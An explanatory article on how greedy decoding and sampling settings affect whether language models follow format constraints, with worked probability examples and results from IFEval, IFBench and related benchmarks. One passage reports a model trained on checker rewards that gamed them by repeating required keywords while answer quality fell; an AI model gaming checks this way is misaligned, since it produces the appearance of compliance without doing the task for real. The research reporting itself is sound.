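# Greedy Decoding, Sampling and Compliance with Format Constraints in Language Models

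## What do decoding settings change, and what counts as following a format instruction?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and gives each of them a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, the decoding strategy, then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Users often want the output in a particular form, such as a summary of fixed length, a reply that opens with set words, or data that another program can read. Few researchers have tested directly whether greedy decoding or sampling produces the requested form more reliably, and much of the evidence comes from side experiments in papers on other topics.

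A question about the tides might end with the instruction "Answer in exactly three sentences, begin with 'In short', do not use the word 'very'." A short program can check each part. It compares the first eight characters of the reply with "In short" and searches for "very" as a whole word, ignoring case, since "every" contains the same four letters. Counting sentences is harder, because a program that counts full stops will find an extra sentence in "Dr. Smith" or "3.5 metres". The checker needs a sentence splitter that can handle abbreviations and decimals, and two reasonable splitters can give different counts for the same reply.

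Each of these three requirements is a format constraint, meaning an explicit requirement on the form of the output. The compliance rate is the share of replies that satisfy every format constraint in the prompt.

### From scores to tokens

The raw output of the model at each step is a list of scores, called logits, one per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters as a divisor:

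p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens can start the reply about tides, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| First token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "In" | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.563 |
| "The" | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.289 |
| "Sure" | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.148 |

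At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "In" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps between scores and raises the probability of "In". Raising the temperature to 1.5 narrows the gaps. Only "In" can lead to the required opening, so the first token is a constraint token, one whose choice decides whether the constraint holds. The chance of losing the opening at this step is 13% at T = 0.5, 33% at T = 1 and 44% at T = 1.5.

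The tokens keep the same ranking at every positive temperature, because the ratio between the probabilities of tokens i and j is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), which is above 1 whenever token i has the higher score. Greedy decoding therefore picks "In" in every column, and temperature affects only sampling.

Most systems that sample also truncate, which means that they remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave the reason: tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable alone, together hold enough probability to derail a text. Three rules are common:

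- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

The decoder then rescales the surviving probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws.

Top-p sampling can work like greedy decoding at a single position. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that GPT-2, an older model, gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". With p set to 0.95, top-p keeps only "is" and excludes good continuations such as "was".

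At high temperatures top-p has the opposite weakness and keeps too many tokens, because the flattened distribution needs many of them to reach the threshold. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which proposed min-p, illustrates this with a sentence about rainbows in which the next word should be "light". The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but 34.4% at T = 3. Top-p raised the latter to only 38.2%. Min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight", which raised "light" to 80.9%.

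Developers release their models with several of these settings enabled together. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) lists the default values for some recent open models: temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for two Qwen3.5 models, and temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64 for a Gemma 4 model. With the invented scores above, the Qwen settings give "In" a probability of 0.771 before truncation. Top-p then removes "Sure", which raises "In" to 0.807. The Gemma settings remove nothing, so "In" stays at 0.665. Both count as "sampling with default settings", but the chance of a wrong first token is 19% with the Qwen settings and 33% with the Gemma settings. A result for sampling is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states all the values.

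### Why temperature 0 is a separate rule

The softmax formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1 (provided no other token ties with it), so software makers call greedy decoding "temperature 0". At this setting, the program skips the division and picks the token with the highest score.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, computes the greedy choice in a separate step. When a batch mixes greedy and sampled requests, it replaces each temperature of zero with 1 to avoid dividing by zero, then keeps the greedy token for the greedy requests. A temperature of zero also switches off top-k, top-p and min-p.

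Other software rejects a temperature of 0.0. *Why ValueError*, by MengboZhou, shows the error that Hugging Face's Transformers library returned for this value with sampling turned on. The message gives do_sample=False as the setting for greedy decoding.

A temperature reported as "T near 0" can still mean sampling. vLLM raises any temperature between 0 and 0.01 to 0.01 to prevent numerical errors. At that temperature, if two tokens' scores differ by 0.01, the higher-scoring one would be chosen over the other only about 73% of the time. Such near-ties may be rare, but they are the cases where sampling could determine whether the output meets a format constraint.

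vLLM applies repetition penalties and lists of excluded words before it picks the highest-scoring token. A run at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty therefore chooses the token with the highest altered score, which could hurt compliance with a format that needs the same marker on every line. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical output from run to run, because floating-point effects on the graphics processor leave some variation (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, 2026).

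### Where in the text a constraint can fail

Decoding acts token by token, so it helps to sort constraints by the tokens that can break them.

When a reply must open with a set phrase such as "In short", its first token or first few tokens determine whether it complies. Later text can't change that result, whether the reply began with "In short" or with "Sure".

A reply complies with a ban on a word only if the decoder never produces that word at any step, so a longer reply has more chances to break the ban. The same applies to bans on commas or capital letters.

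Count and length constraints apply to the whole text, not to any single word. A reply that must have "exactly three sentences" fails if it ends after the second or continues into a fourth, so the tokens that matter most are the ones that close a sentence and the special token that ends the reply. The right choice for these tokens depends on everything before them, because the nearby wording may look much the same after two sentences as after three.

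JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, follows a grammar that determines which characters may come next, given the text so far. After an opening brace, for instance, only a quotation mark, a closing brace or white space may follow. A JSON schema adds requirements on the fields and the types of their values. Because a program can work out which continuations are valid, this kind of constraint suits constrained decoding, in which the decoder blocks every token that would make valid output impossible.

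Many real instructions mix these kinds. For example, "Put the keyword in the second sentence, as its fourth word" combines a count with a choice at one position, and that position depends on the earlier text.

### IFEval and its scoring

The standard test in this area is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and uses 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify. The researchers attached one to three instructions to each base prompt, used a language model to filter out illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

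Eleven of IFEval's 25 instruction types set the number of words, sentences, paragraphs, bullet points, keyword uses or similar items. Five apply at every position in the reply, including forbidden words, no commas and all lowercase. One requires JSON. None simply requires the whole reply to begin with given words. The closest types set the first word of a given paragraph or require the model to repeat the request before answering. The sentence limits use "at least", "around" or "at most", but not "exactly". An average IFEval score therefore mostly measures compliance with counts and layout, and it is weak evidence of whether a model will follow an instruction like "begin with 'In short'".

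Zhou and colleagues score each reply in two ways. Strict scoring runs the check on the reply as it stands. Loose scoring runs the same check on eight versions of the reply and counts a pass if any version passes:

loose(reply, instruction) = pass if strict(version_t(reply), instruction) passes for any t from 1 to 8

The eight versions are the original reply and the seven produced by applying three edits singly, in pairs and all together. The edits are deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. They are meant to keep a reply from failing because it puts the required closing phrase in bold or starts with "Sure, here it is:". Since the original is included, the loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

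Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring also passes some failures, such as a reply that meets its word limit only after its first line is removed. The problem seems worse for required openings. A reply with "Sure, here it is:" on its first line and "In short" on the next would pass a loose check for the opening "In short", but a program that requires that opening would still reject it. Strict scores are therefore the better guide to the question here.

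There is a further choice between scoring per prompt and scoring per instruction. A reply about the tides that has the right opening and no "very" but runs to four sentences earns nothing per prompt and two passes out of three per instruction. Combining the two choices gives four scores for the same set of replies, which Zhou and colleagues reported for two models of 2023:

| Scoring | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
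| --- | --- | --- |
| Per prompt, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Per prompt, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Per instruction, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Per instruction, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

These models are long out of date, but their results still show that the scoring method alone can change GPT-4's result by more than 8 points and PaLM 2 S's by 16. Changes that large could easily hide a modest difference between greedy decoding and sampling, so a comparison of decoding settings has to use the same scoring method throughout.

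### IFBench and the limits of a pass

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated models well. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, and argued that developers had fitted their models to its 25 instruction types. Their replacement benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts, each combining a real user request held out from public release with one or two constraints. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. IFBench keeps IFEval's strict and loose scoring.

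The new constraints are harder and more unusual. A reply might have to start with a verb, avoid consecutive words that share a first letter, keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, or nest brackets five levels deep. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of early 2025, scored below 50% on IFBench.

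Researchers still use the two benchmarks together. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports strict accuracy on both, per prompt and per instruction. *LIFT* (2026) uses constraints that cover only part of a reply, whereas IFBench's constraints apply to the whole reply.

Passing either benchmark shows only that a response has the required form. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu 3 with the checking programs as the reward, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They also show a model that responded to a word problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords in bold, over and over.

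*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that greedy decoding can amplify repetition. A greedy reply stuck in a loop may still pass a check for banned words. For an Arabic-centred model family, *Jais 2* (2026) uses IFEval-style scoring that prevents this by giving zero to any reply that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever explicit constraints it meets.

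### Which models, and at which settings

A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is then trained on requests and suitable replies, usually in a fixed chat layout. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) compared the two kinds on an instruction to output only a number. The base model OLMoE-7B complied about 0% of the time, and the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5-3B complied 100% of the time. These rates were the same under greedy decoding and at every temperature up to 1.0.

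Evaluators have no common decoding setting, even for instruction-tuned models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (Liquid AI, 2025) uses greedy decoding and a cap of 4,096 tokens per reply for both IFEval and IFBench. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for length instructions, sets the temperature to 0.8 for models that do not write out reasoning before they answer. For reasoning models, it uses medium reasoning effort where that control is available.

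Both choices are defensible. A greedy score describes the single reply that the model's top choices lead to, and a score at 0.8 describes random draws from a wide range of possible replies. But a reader who compares one paper's greedy score with another's sampled score cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the model. Differences in scoring can also make results hard to compare. Liquid AI's IFEval figure of 79.56% for its LFM2-2.6B model is the average of all four IFEval scores, so it is not comparable with a strict per-prompt figure from elsewhere. Averaged the same way, the GPT-4 of 2023 would score 81.3%, more than 4 points above its strict per-prompt result.

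## Why might greedy decoding keep a constraint that sampling breaks, or the reverse?

The question about the tides has many possible replies, some of which satisfy every constraint. If these compliant replies have a total probability of p, a sampled reply complies with probability p. Greedy decoding gives one reply, apart from small variations between runs, so its compliance rate on that prompt is 0 or 1. This rate is higher than sampling's by 1 − p if the greedy reply complies, and lower by p if it doesn't.

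Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, give a formula for p that works with any checker whose verdict depends only on the reply:

p = sum over all complete replies s of P(s) × pass(s)

Here P(s) is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens at T = 1, and pass(s) is 1 for a reply that passes and 0 for one that fails. Other temperatures and truncation rules change P(s), and therefore p. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so computing the full sum is impractical for a reply of normal length. Researchers usually estimate p by sampling replies and counting the passes. Wadhwa and colleagues instead bound p with a program that always extends the most probable unfinished reply and adds up the probabilities of the passing and failing replies it finds. If the passing replies found so far have a total probability of 0.55 and the failing ones 0.25,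 p must lie between 0.55 and 0.75. They built the program for safety checks, such as whether a model writes insecure code, but the same formula works when pass(s) checks the number of sentences.

### Many small risks

Suppose the prompt asks for ten sentences that all begin with "Tides". At the start of each sentence, "Tides" has a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong token has 0.1. Sampling at T = 1 gets all ten right with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. Greedy decoding complies because it always picks the most probable token, which is "Tides" each time.

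A lower temperature closes most of this gap. Dividing the scores by T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so at T = 0.5 the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. The chance of ten correct openings is then (81/82)^10, or about 0.88.

Much depends on how many wrong tokens share the remaining 0.1. The table gives the chance of ten correct openings when one wrong token has the full 0.1 and when ten wrong tokens have 0.01 each.

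| Decoding | One wrong token | Ten wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 88% | 99% |
| T = 1 | 35% | 35% |
| T = 1.5 | 13% | 2% |

The two columns agree at T = 1 and then diverge sharply as the temperature rises, because a high temperature raises the probability of each unlikely token separately. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise tokens exceed 90% at temperatures above 2 under top-k, top-p and min-p, so these truncation methods don't remove the problem. The experiments measured text quality and reasoning, though, so that figure can't be converted into a compliance rate.

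Sampling often departs from the greedy text, but most departures are harmless. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the top word has probability 0.45 at every step, so sampling follows the greedy path for ten steps with probability 0.45^10, or about once in 2,900 attempts. Many of those differences don't affect compliance, since a reply about the tides can say "ocean" or "sea" without breaking any of its constraints. The risk of breaking a constraint compounds only over the tokens that the constraint depends on.

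### When the favourite token is wrong

Suppose the reply must open with "In short", but the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "In" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding always picks "Sure", so it fails every time. If "short" always follows "In", sampling succeeds 40% of the time. That is useful when a checker can pick the good reply out of several.

In this case, the compliance rate falls to 31% at T = 0.5 and rises to 43% at T = 1.5. The common advice to lower the temperature for reliable formatting assumes that the most probable token satisfies the constraint.

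Greedy decoding can break a constraint even when most of the probability is on compliant tokens. For example, one IFBench constraint requires a reply to start with a verb. If three verbs have a probability of 0.2 each and "The" has 0.4, sampling complies 60% of the time, but greedy decoding picks "The" and fails.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case with JSON. The prompt asks for an algebra answer inside a JSON object, but most of the probability for the first token is on conversational openings that begin with "Ok" or "Th". In the paper's toy example, the total probability of the valid next tokens, called the "feasible mass", was near zero for the early tokens and never reached 0.53. When valid first tokens are this unlikely, greedy decoding scores 0 and sampling scores barely more, so the choice between them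 hardly matters. Getting valid JSON then requires changing the prompt or making the decoder enforce the format.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) multiplies the total probability of valid tokens at each step along the path of the correct answer. A product of 1 means that the model already follows the format, so enforcing it would change nothing. But the product is a poor guide to whether greedy decoding will follow the format. Fifty steps with a valid probability of 0.99 give a product of about 0.61, the same as a single step at 0.61. Greedy decoding passes all fifty steps if a valid token ranks first at each, but it could fail the single step if three valid verbs split the 0.61 and an invalid token such as "The" ranks above each of them.

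### A likely start that leads the wrong way

A token that breaks no constraint itself can make a later violation likely. Suppose the tides reply must have exactly three sentences and can start with either token A or token B. Token A has probability 0.6 and begins a statement that tides have several causes, and 70% of the replies that start this way run past three sentences. Token B has probability 0.4 and begins a statement about the Moon's gravity, and all the replies that start this way have exactly three sentences. Sampling complies with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58. Greedy decoding picks A and then the likelier continuation, which runs past three sentences.

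It is tempting to think that greedy decoding at least finds the most probable reply, but it need not. Suppose there are two ways to run over after A, each with a conditional probability of 0.35, and one way to comply after either start:

| Reply | Probability | Complies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then the first long ending | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 | No |
| A, then the second long ending | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 | No |
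| A, then a short ending | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 | Yes |
| B, then a short ending | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | Yes |

Greedy decoding still starts with A and produces a reply of probability 0.21, although a compliant reply has probability 0.40. It picks the most probable token at each step, but the most probable reply starts with the less probable token. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step, would find the compliant reply here with two beams. Zenn and Geiping (2026) explain in *When are likely answers right?* that beam search with one beam is greedy decoding, and that with enough beams to avoid discarding anything it returns the most probable text.

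They also prove that lowering the temperature token by token is generally different from favouring texts that are probable as a whole. In the table's example, T = 0.5 lowers the compliance rate from 58% to 49%, because it strengthens the preference for A without accounting for what follows A. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete replies and rescaling them, which is the whole-text equivalent of T = 0.5, raises compliance to 69%.

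The token-level rule doesn't look ahead. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) corrects this for text that must follow a grammar by multiplying each next token's probability by the probability that a valid text will follow it. That gives A a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and B a weight of 0.40, so B should win 69% of the draws. Ordinary decoders don't do this because computing the weights exactly would require summing over every possible continuation.

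Zenn and Geiping's results suggest that finding the most probable reply wouldn't help much with real instructions, at least for models of up to about 8 billion parameters. They compared the probability of replies with their correctness for Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks, including IFEval. Across IFEval's prompts, the more probable replies of base models were less likely to be correct. For instruction-tuned models, the correlation was positive but small. Among 32 replies to the same prompt, drawn at a temperature of 0.25, the correlation varied around zero on every benchmark except a mathematical one. This comparison matters most here, because a decoder chooses between replies to one prompt.

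### From one prompt to a benchmark

Either method can score higher on a benchmark, because the score is an average over prompts. Suppose that compliance on each of 100 prompts depends on one choice between two tokens. The compliant token has a probability of 0.95 on 80 of the prompts and 0.3 on the other 20. Greedy decoding passes the 80 and fails the 20, so it scores 80%. Sampling at T = 1 scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82% on average. If the probability on the 20 hard prompts is 0.1 instead, the greedy score stays at 80% and the average sampled score falls to 78%.

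The gap has two parts:

sampling − greedy = (share of prompts greedy fails × average p on them) − (share greedy passes × average 1 − p on them)

The first product is the share of replies in which sampling keeps a constraint that greedy decoding breaks, and the second is the share in which the reverse happens. These shares are 6% and 4% in the first version, and 2% and 4% in the second. Sampling and greedy decoding comply equally often when the hard prompts have p = 0.2.

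The differences on individual prompts are therefore much larger than the average difference of 2 points. In the first version, sampling is 30 points better on each hard prompt and 5 points worse on each easy one. For a user with one fixed prompt, the result on that prompt is what matters, and the benchmark average may favor the method that does worse on it.

Nor does the effect of temperature have to run in one direction:

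| Decoding | Hard prompts at 0.3 | Hard prompts at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| T = 0.5 | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| T = 1 | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| T = 1.5 | 77.4% | 73.9% |

With hard prompts at 0.3, T = 0.5 is the best of these settings, removing nearly all the slips and keeping about half of the rescues. A study that compares only greedy decoding with T = 1 would not show this.

For these 100 prompts, greedy decoding passes exactly when p is above one half, which makes them simpler than real prompts. This rule does not always hold elsewhere. Greedy decoding passes on the ten sentences about tides, where p = 0.35, but fails on the three-sentence reply, where p = 0.58. So even knowing p exactly for every prompt would not be enough to predict the greedy score.

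### How real text departs from the examples

The ten-sentence example treats the openings as independent, but the probabilities can be multiplied without that assumption if each is conditional on all the earlier openings being correct. Conditioning this way is enough because a single wrong opening breaks the constraint, whatever comes next. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a product rule of this kind for a decoder that draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps, and the same reasoning applies to ordinary sampling.

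If the openings are independent, the probability of getting the next one right stays at 0.9 regardless of the earlier ones. But a model that has already opened five sentences with "Tides" may well be more likely to open the sixth that way. Suppose half of all replies get every opening right, while the other half get each one right independently with probability 0.8. On average, 90% of openings are still right, but 55% of replies get all ten right, compared with 35% if all openings were independent. Readers therefore can't work out how many whole replies comply from per-sentence accuracy alone.

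The example also allows only one decision per sentence, whereas real replies involve many, and under some constraints later decisions can make up for earlier ones. A reply that is running long can join two clauses with a semicolon and still finish in three sentences, but the model can't remove a banned word once it has generated it. Sampling should therefore reduce compliance with count constraints by less than simple multiplication suggests, provided the model keeps track of the count.

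Greedy decoding keeps the constraint only if "Tides" remains the most probable word at each opening in the text it generates. After seven identical openings, another word might become more probable. If that happens once, the greedy reply fails on every run.

### Do a few tokens decide the outcome?

If compliance usually depended on one or two tokens, the single-choice examples would describe real prompts well. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on a different question, how small models learn from larger ones. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write four replies to each of the 541 IFEval prompts at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, computed its own next-token probabilities for the same replies. At selected positions where the two models' most probable tokens differed, the researchers replaced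 the small model's token with the larger model's most probable token and let the small model continue.

They ran this both before and after training the small model to imitate the larger one. After training, the small model on its own passed 66.3% of prompts under strict scoring. Replacing about 18 tokens per reply, at the positions where the models' probabilities differed most, raised the pass rate to 72.0%. Loosening the threshold, which gave about 84 replacements per reply, raised it to 74.0%. The first 18 replacements added an average of about 0.3 percentage points each, and the next 66 about 0.03 each.

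So some positions matter much more than others, but more than one or two of them do. Results on mathematics problems were similar. One replacement in a failed attempt raised the success rate from 9.9% to 11.3%, while hundreds of replacements per attempt, on a different set of problems, raised it from 28.4% to 74.5%. In another set of IFEval runs, an average of about half a replacement per reply changed the score by between −1.1 and +0.7 points. This is weak evidence against a single decisive token, because the researchers chose those positions by how training had affected them, not by their relevance to the constraint. IFEval also mostly tests counts and layout, so we can infer little from this result about required openings.

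Before training, replacing tokens at nearly 90% of the disagreements brought the small model to about 76%, compared with the larger model's 83.9%. Li and colleagues point out that the small model was still sampling wherever both models ranked the same token first, and that the larger model may give the correct token more probability there. Under greedy decoding, both models would produce the same token at those positions. If their explanation is right, part of the remaining gap comes from the kind of repeated slips in the ten-sentence example, although the uncorrected disagreements must account for some of it too.

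Training lowered the small model's average probability for its top token from 97.4% to 93.2% at positions where both models ranked the same token first before and after training. At these positions, greedy decoding would still choose that token, but sampling at T = 1 would choose a different one about 6.8% of the time, up from 2.6%. The small model's IFEval score did not improve overall, even though its top token changed to match the larger model's at 15% of the positions where the two had originally differed. Li and colleagues suspect that the spread of probability to other tokens cancelled out the gains, but they did not run the greedy comparison that would test this.

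In one experiment, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced a model to continue a story with each of many candidate tokens, completed the text greedily, and had another model grade the result. Good and bad candidates were mixed together far down the ranking. After the word "In", the token ranked 10,002nd led to a story with full marks, while the one ranked 208th produced the non-word "Ineeded". This mixing doesn't affect greedy decoding as long as the top token is good, but it does affect sampling, because no cutoff can keep all the good tokens and exclude the bad ones. However, the grades were for grammar, sense and overall quality, and they agreed with human labels only 81% of the time.

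Their other experiments come closer to format constraints, because a program can list every valid answer. One prompt asked for random digits separated by commas without spaces, and another for the name of a US state with no explanation. The researchers could therefore calculate p exactly, and they call it "validity". Higher temperatures spread probability over more of the valid answers, but invalid answers gained even more. For digits, the conflict between validity and variety grew as the sequence lengthened from two numbers to four. Someone who only wants compliance can keep the temperature low and ignore the loss of variety.

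A cutoff can separate valid tokens from invalid ones only if all the valid ones rank higher, which was true in one task but not in another. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named US states, keeping exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones gave perfect validity and full variety. Every valid token therefore outranked every invalid one, so greedy decoding would also have complied. When the prompt for a number also restricted the sum of its digits, the same cutoff did not achieve this result, so some invalid tokens must have ranked above valid ones. Under that restriction, whether a digit is valid depends on the digits before it, much as a limit on sentence count depends on the sentences already written.

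## What do benchmark-wide comparisons of greedy and sampled output show?

Across whole benchmarks, greedy decoding usually does as well as sampling or better, but the gap ranges from nothing to tens of points, and in a few cases sampling does clearly better. Most of these comparisons measured something other than format, such as whether answers were correct or whether the model followed simple rules. Published comparisons of greedy and sampled replies on IFEval or IFBench seem to be very rare, so much of the evidence comes from related tests.

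### Two early tests with different results

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a test of 820 instructions that add as many as five constraints to a simple request. Format is the concern of 150 instructions. One of these asks for a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation", then limits each explanation to 20 words. Most of the other instructions concern content, style, the user's situation or patterns set by examples. Programs check the answers to closed questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers to open-ended questions.

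The researchers varied the temperature for four models, with T = 0 as greedy decoding. The best temperature seemed to be "somewhere in the middle". They give the results only as a plot, so the size of the advantage is unclear. They suggest that some variability helps a model capture the nuances of complex instructions, but they did not test this. They used T = 0 for their main results on 13 models.

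*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a steady decline instead. Its benchmark, RuLES, has 14 scenarios with rules that a short program can check. Some rules forbid a string, such as a secret key, and others require a set reply, such as "Hello World!" after a trigger word. These resemble format constraints on banned words and fixed wording. In many test cases, however, the user tries to make the model break the rule, so a failure may be due to that pressure.

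Mu and colleagues drew 32 replies to each of 1,695 test cases from the base version of Llama-2 7B, at several temperatures. The average pass rate fell linearly, by 12.4% between greedy decoding and T = 0.9. At T = 0.9, 224 cases passed every time, 266 failed every time and the other 1,205 (71%) had mixed results. The share of cases in which a sampled reply could either pass or fail is probably higher than that, since a case with a 5% chance of passing would still fail all 32 draws about 19% of the time.

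Based on this test, Mu and colleagues used greedy decoding by default for every other model. But instruction-tuned models may not respond to temperature the way a base model does.

The two results can both be right, because the tests check different things and score them differently. RuLES looks for exact strings, so a few stray tokens can spoil a prescribed reply. Many FollowBench instructions ask for a tone or a role, which many different wordings can satisfy. RuLES's programs always give the same reply the same score, whereas FollowBench's GPT-4 judge matched the majority of three human experts in 88% of 100 sampled cases. The judge's errors could vary with temperature, for example if it scores livelier wording higher.

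The models and sample sizes differ too. All 13 models in FollowBench's main results are chat models, while Llama-2 7B had no instruction training and likely assigned more probability to tokens that break a rule. The Llama-2 7B test drew 32 replies per case, which averages out most of the random variation from sampling. Jiang and colleagues do not say how many replies they drew per instruction at each temperature. If they drew only one, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by almost 2 points.

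It is also arithmetically possible for an intermediate temperature to perform best, as in the earlier example of 100 prompts, where T = 0.5 beat both greedy decoding and T = 1.

### General benchmarks

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared single greedy replies with repeated samples on seven benchmarks. The researchers tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open models, drawing 16 to 128 samples per prompt. Greedy decoding scored higher in most cases. The gap was widest on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where greedy decoding led for all seven models, by 5.5 to 26.7 percentage points. The largest lead was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solved 58.5% of the problems with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% with sampling.

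The main exception was AlpacaEval 2, the test of general answer quality, where six of the seven models scored higher with sampling, but by 2.4 points at most. The seventh, Mistral-7B-Instruct, did better there with greedy decoding. It also went against the trend on Arena-Hard and MixEval, where it scored very slightly higher with sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better with sampling on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, scoring 50.7 compared with 47.8 for greedy decoding.

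None of the seven benchmarks measures compliance with explicit format constraints. HumanEval comes closest, because the reply has to contain code that runs, but a failure can just as easily come from a logic error. Its large gaps between greedy and sampled output show how much sampling can lower scores when a single wrong token ruins a long, exact answer. A single wrong token is less likely to violate most format constraints. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) also plots a decline in instruction understanding as the temperature rises from 0, but it doesn't test format either.

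Two side results from Song and colleagues may matter more for format. First, greedy replies were usually a little shorter than sampled ones. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct's sampled replies were 15% longer on average, which could push some of them over a length limit. Second, further training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human or model preferences between replies reduced the variation between its samples on several benchmarks. When a model's samples are more alike, the decoding strategy has less effect on compliance, whether or not the typical reply complies.

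According to La Rosa (2026) in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, Shi and colleagues (2024) made a wider comparison of decoding methods and found that the best one depends on the task and the model.

### A reply that must be only a number

The arithmetic test in *Reliability Under Randomness* measured a real format constraint, the instruction to output only the final number. It used 240 problems and three models, with one greedy reply per problem and four at each of three temperatures, which makes 9,360 replies in all. As noted earlier, Qwen2.5-3B always complied and the base model OLMoE-7B almost never did. The third model, the instruction-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, was in between:

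| Decoding | Mixtral-8x7B replies with only a number |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy | 58.8% |
| T = 0.1 | 58.4% |
| T = 0.5 | 58.9% |
| T = 1.0 | 56.7% |

The 2.1-point gap between greedy decoding and sampling at T = 1.0 is about five problems out of 240, which could easily be chance.

The effect may be this small partly because the constraint depends on few tokens. The reply has to start with the number and end straight after it, so sampling has few chances to break the format. Mixtral also added explanations or invented steps in similar proportions at every temperature, which suggests that its most likely tokens already break the format. Lowering the temperature does not correct such failures.

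Averages can be nearly equal even when results on individual problems differ more. The test also provides little evidence about longer replies. Mixtral ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have affected its compliance.

### A small rise in temperature on IFEval

The clearest temperature comparison on IFEval comes from *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new sampling method. Llama 3.3 70B, also compressed to 4 bits, passed 81.2% of prompts under strict scoring at T = 1.0 but only 72.4% at T = 1.15. If the run covered all 541 prompts, the gap is about 48 prompts, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores.

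The same paper's new method, XTC ("exclude top choices"), does nearly the reverse of greedy decoding. When at least two tokens each have a probability above a threshold, here 10%, it sometimes removes all of them except the least probable. The IFEval score was 80.8% when XTC did this at a quarter of such steps. At half of them, it was 79.5%, only 1.7 points below the score without XTC.

So blocking the model's most likely token at uncertain steps did little harm, while a slightly higher temperature did a lot. Weidmann and colleagues attribute this to the model usually giving the tokens that matter most for an instruction a probability above 90%. No other token can then reach 10%, so XTC leaves the step unchanged. A higher temperature raises the chance of a wrong token at every step, including these.

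If they are right, greedy decoding would gain little over T = 1.0 at the uncertain steps, and most of its advantage would come from avoiding rare slips at steps where the model is nearly certain. But the IFEval comparison has no greedy run, so it can't show whether that advantage exists or how large it is.

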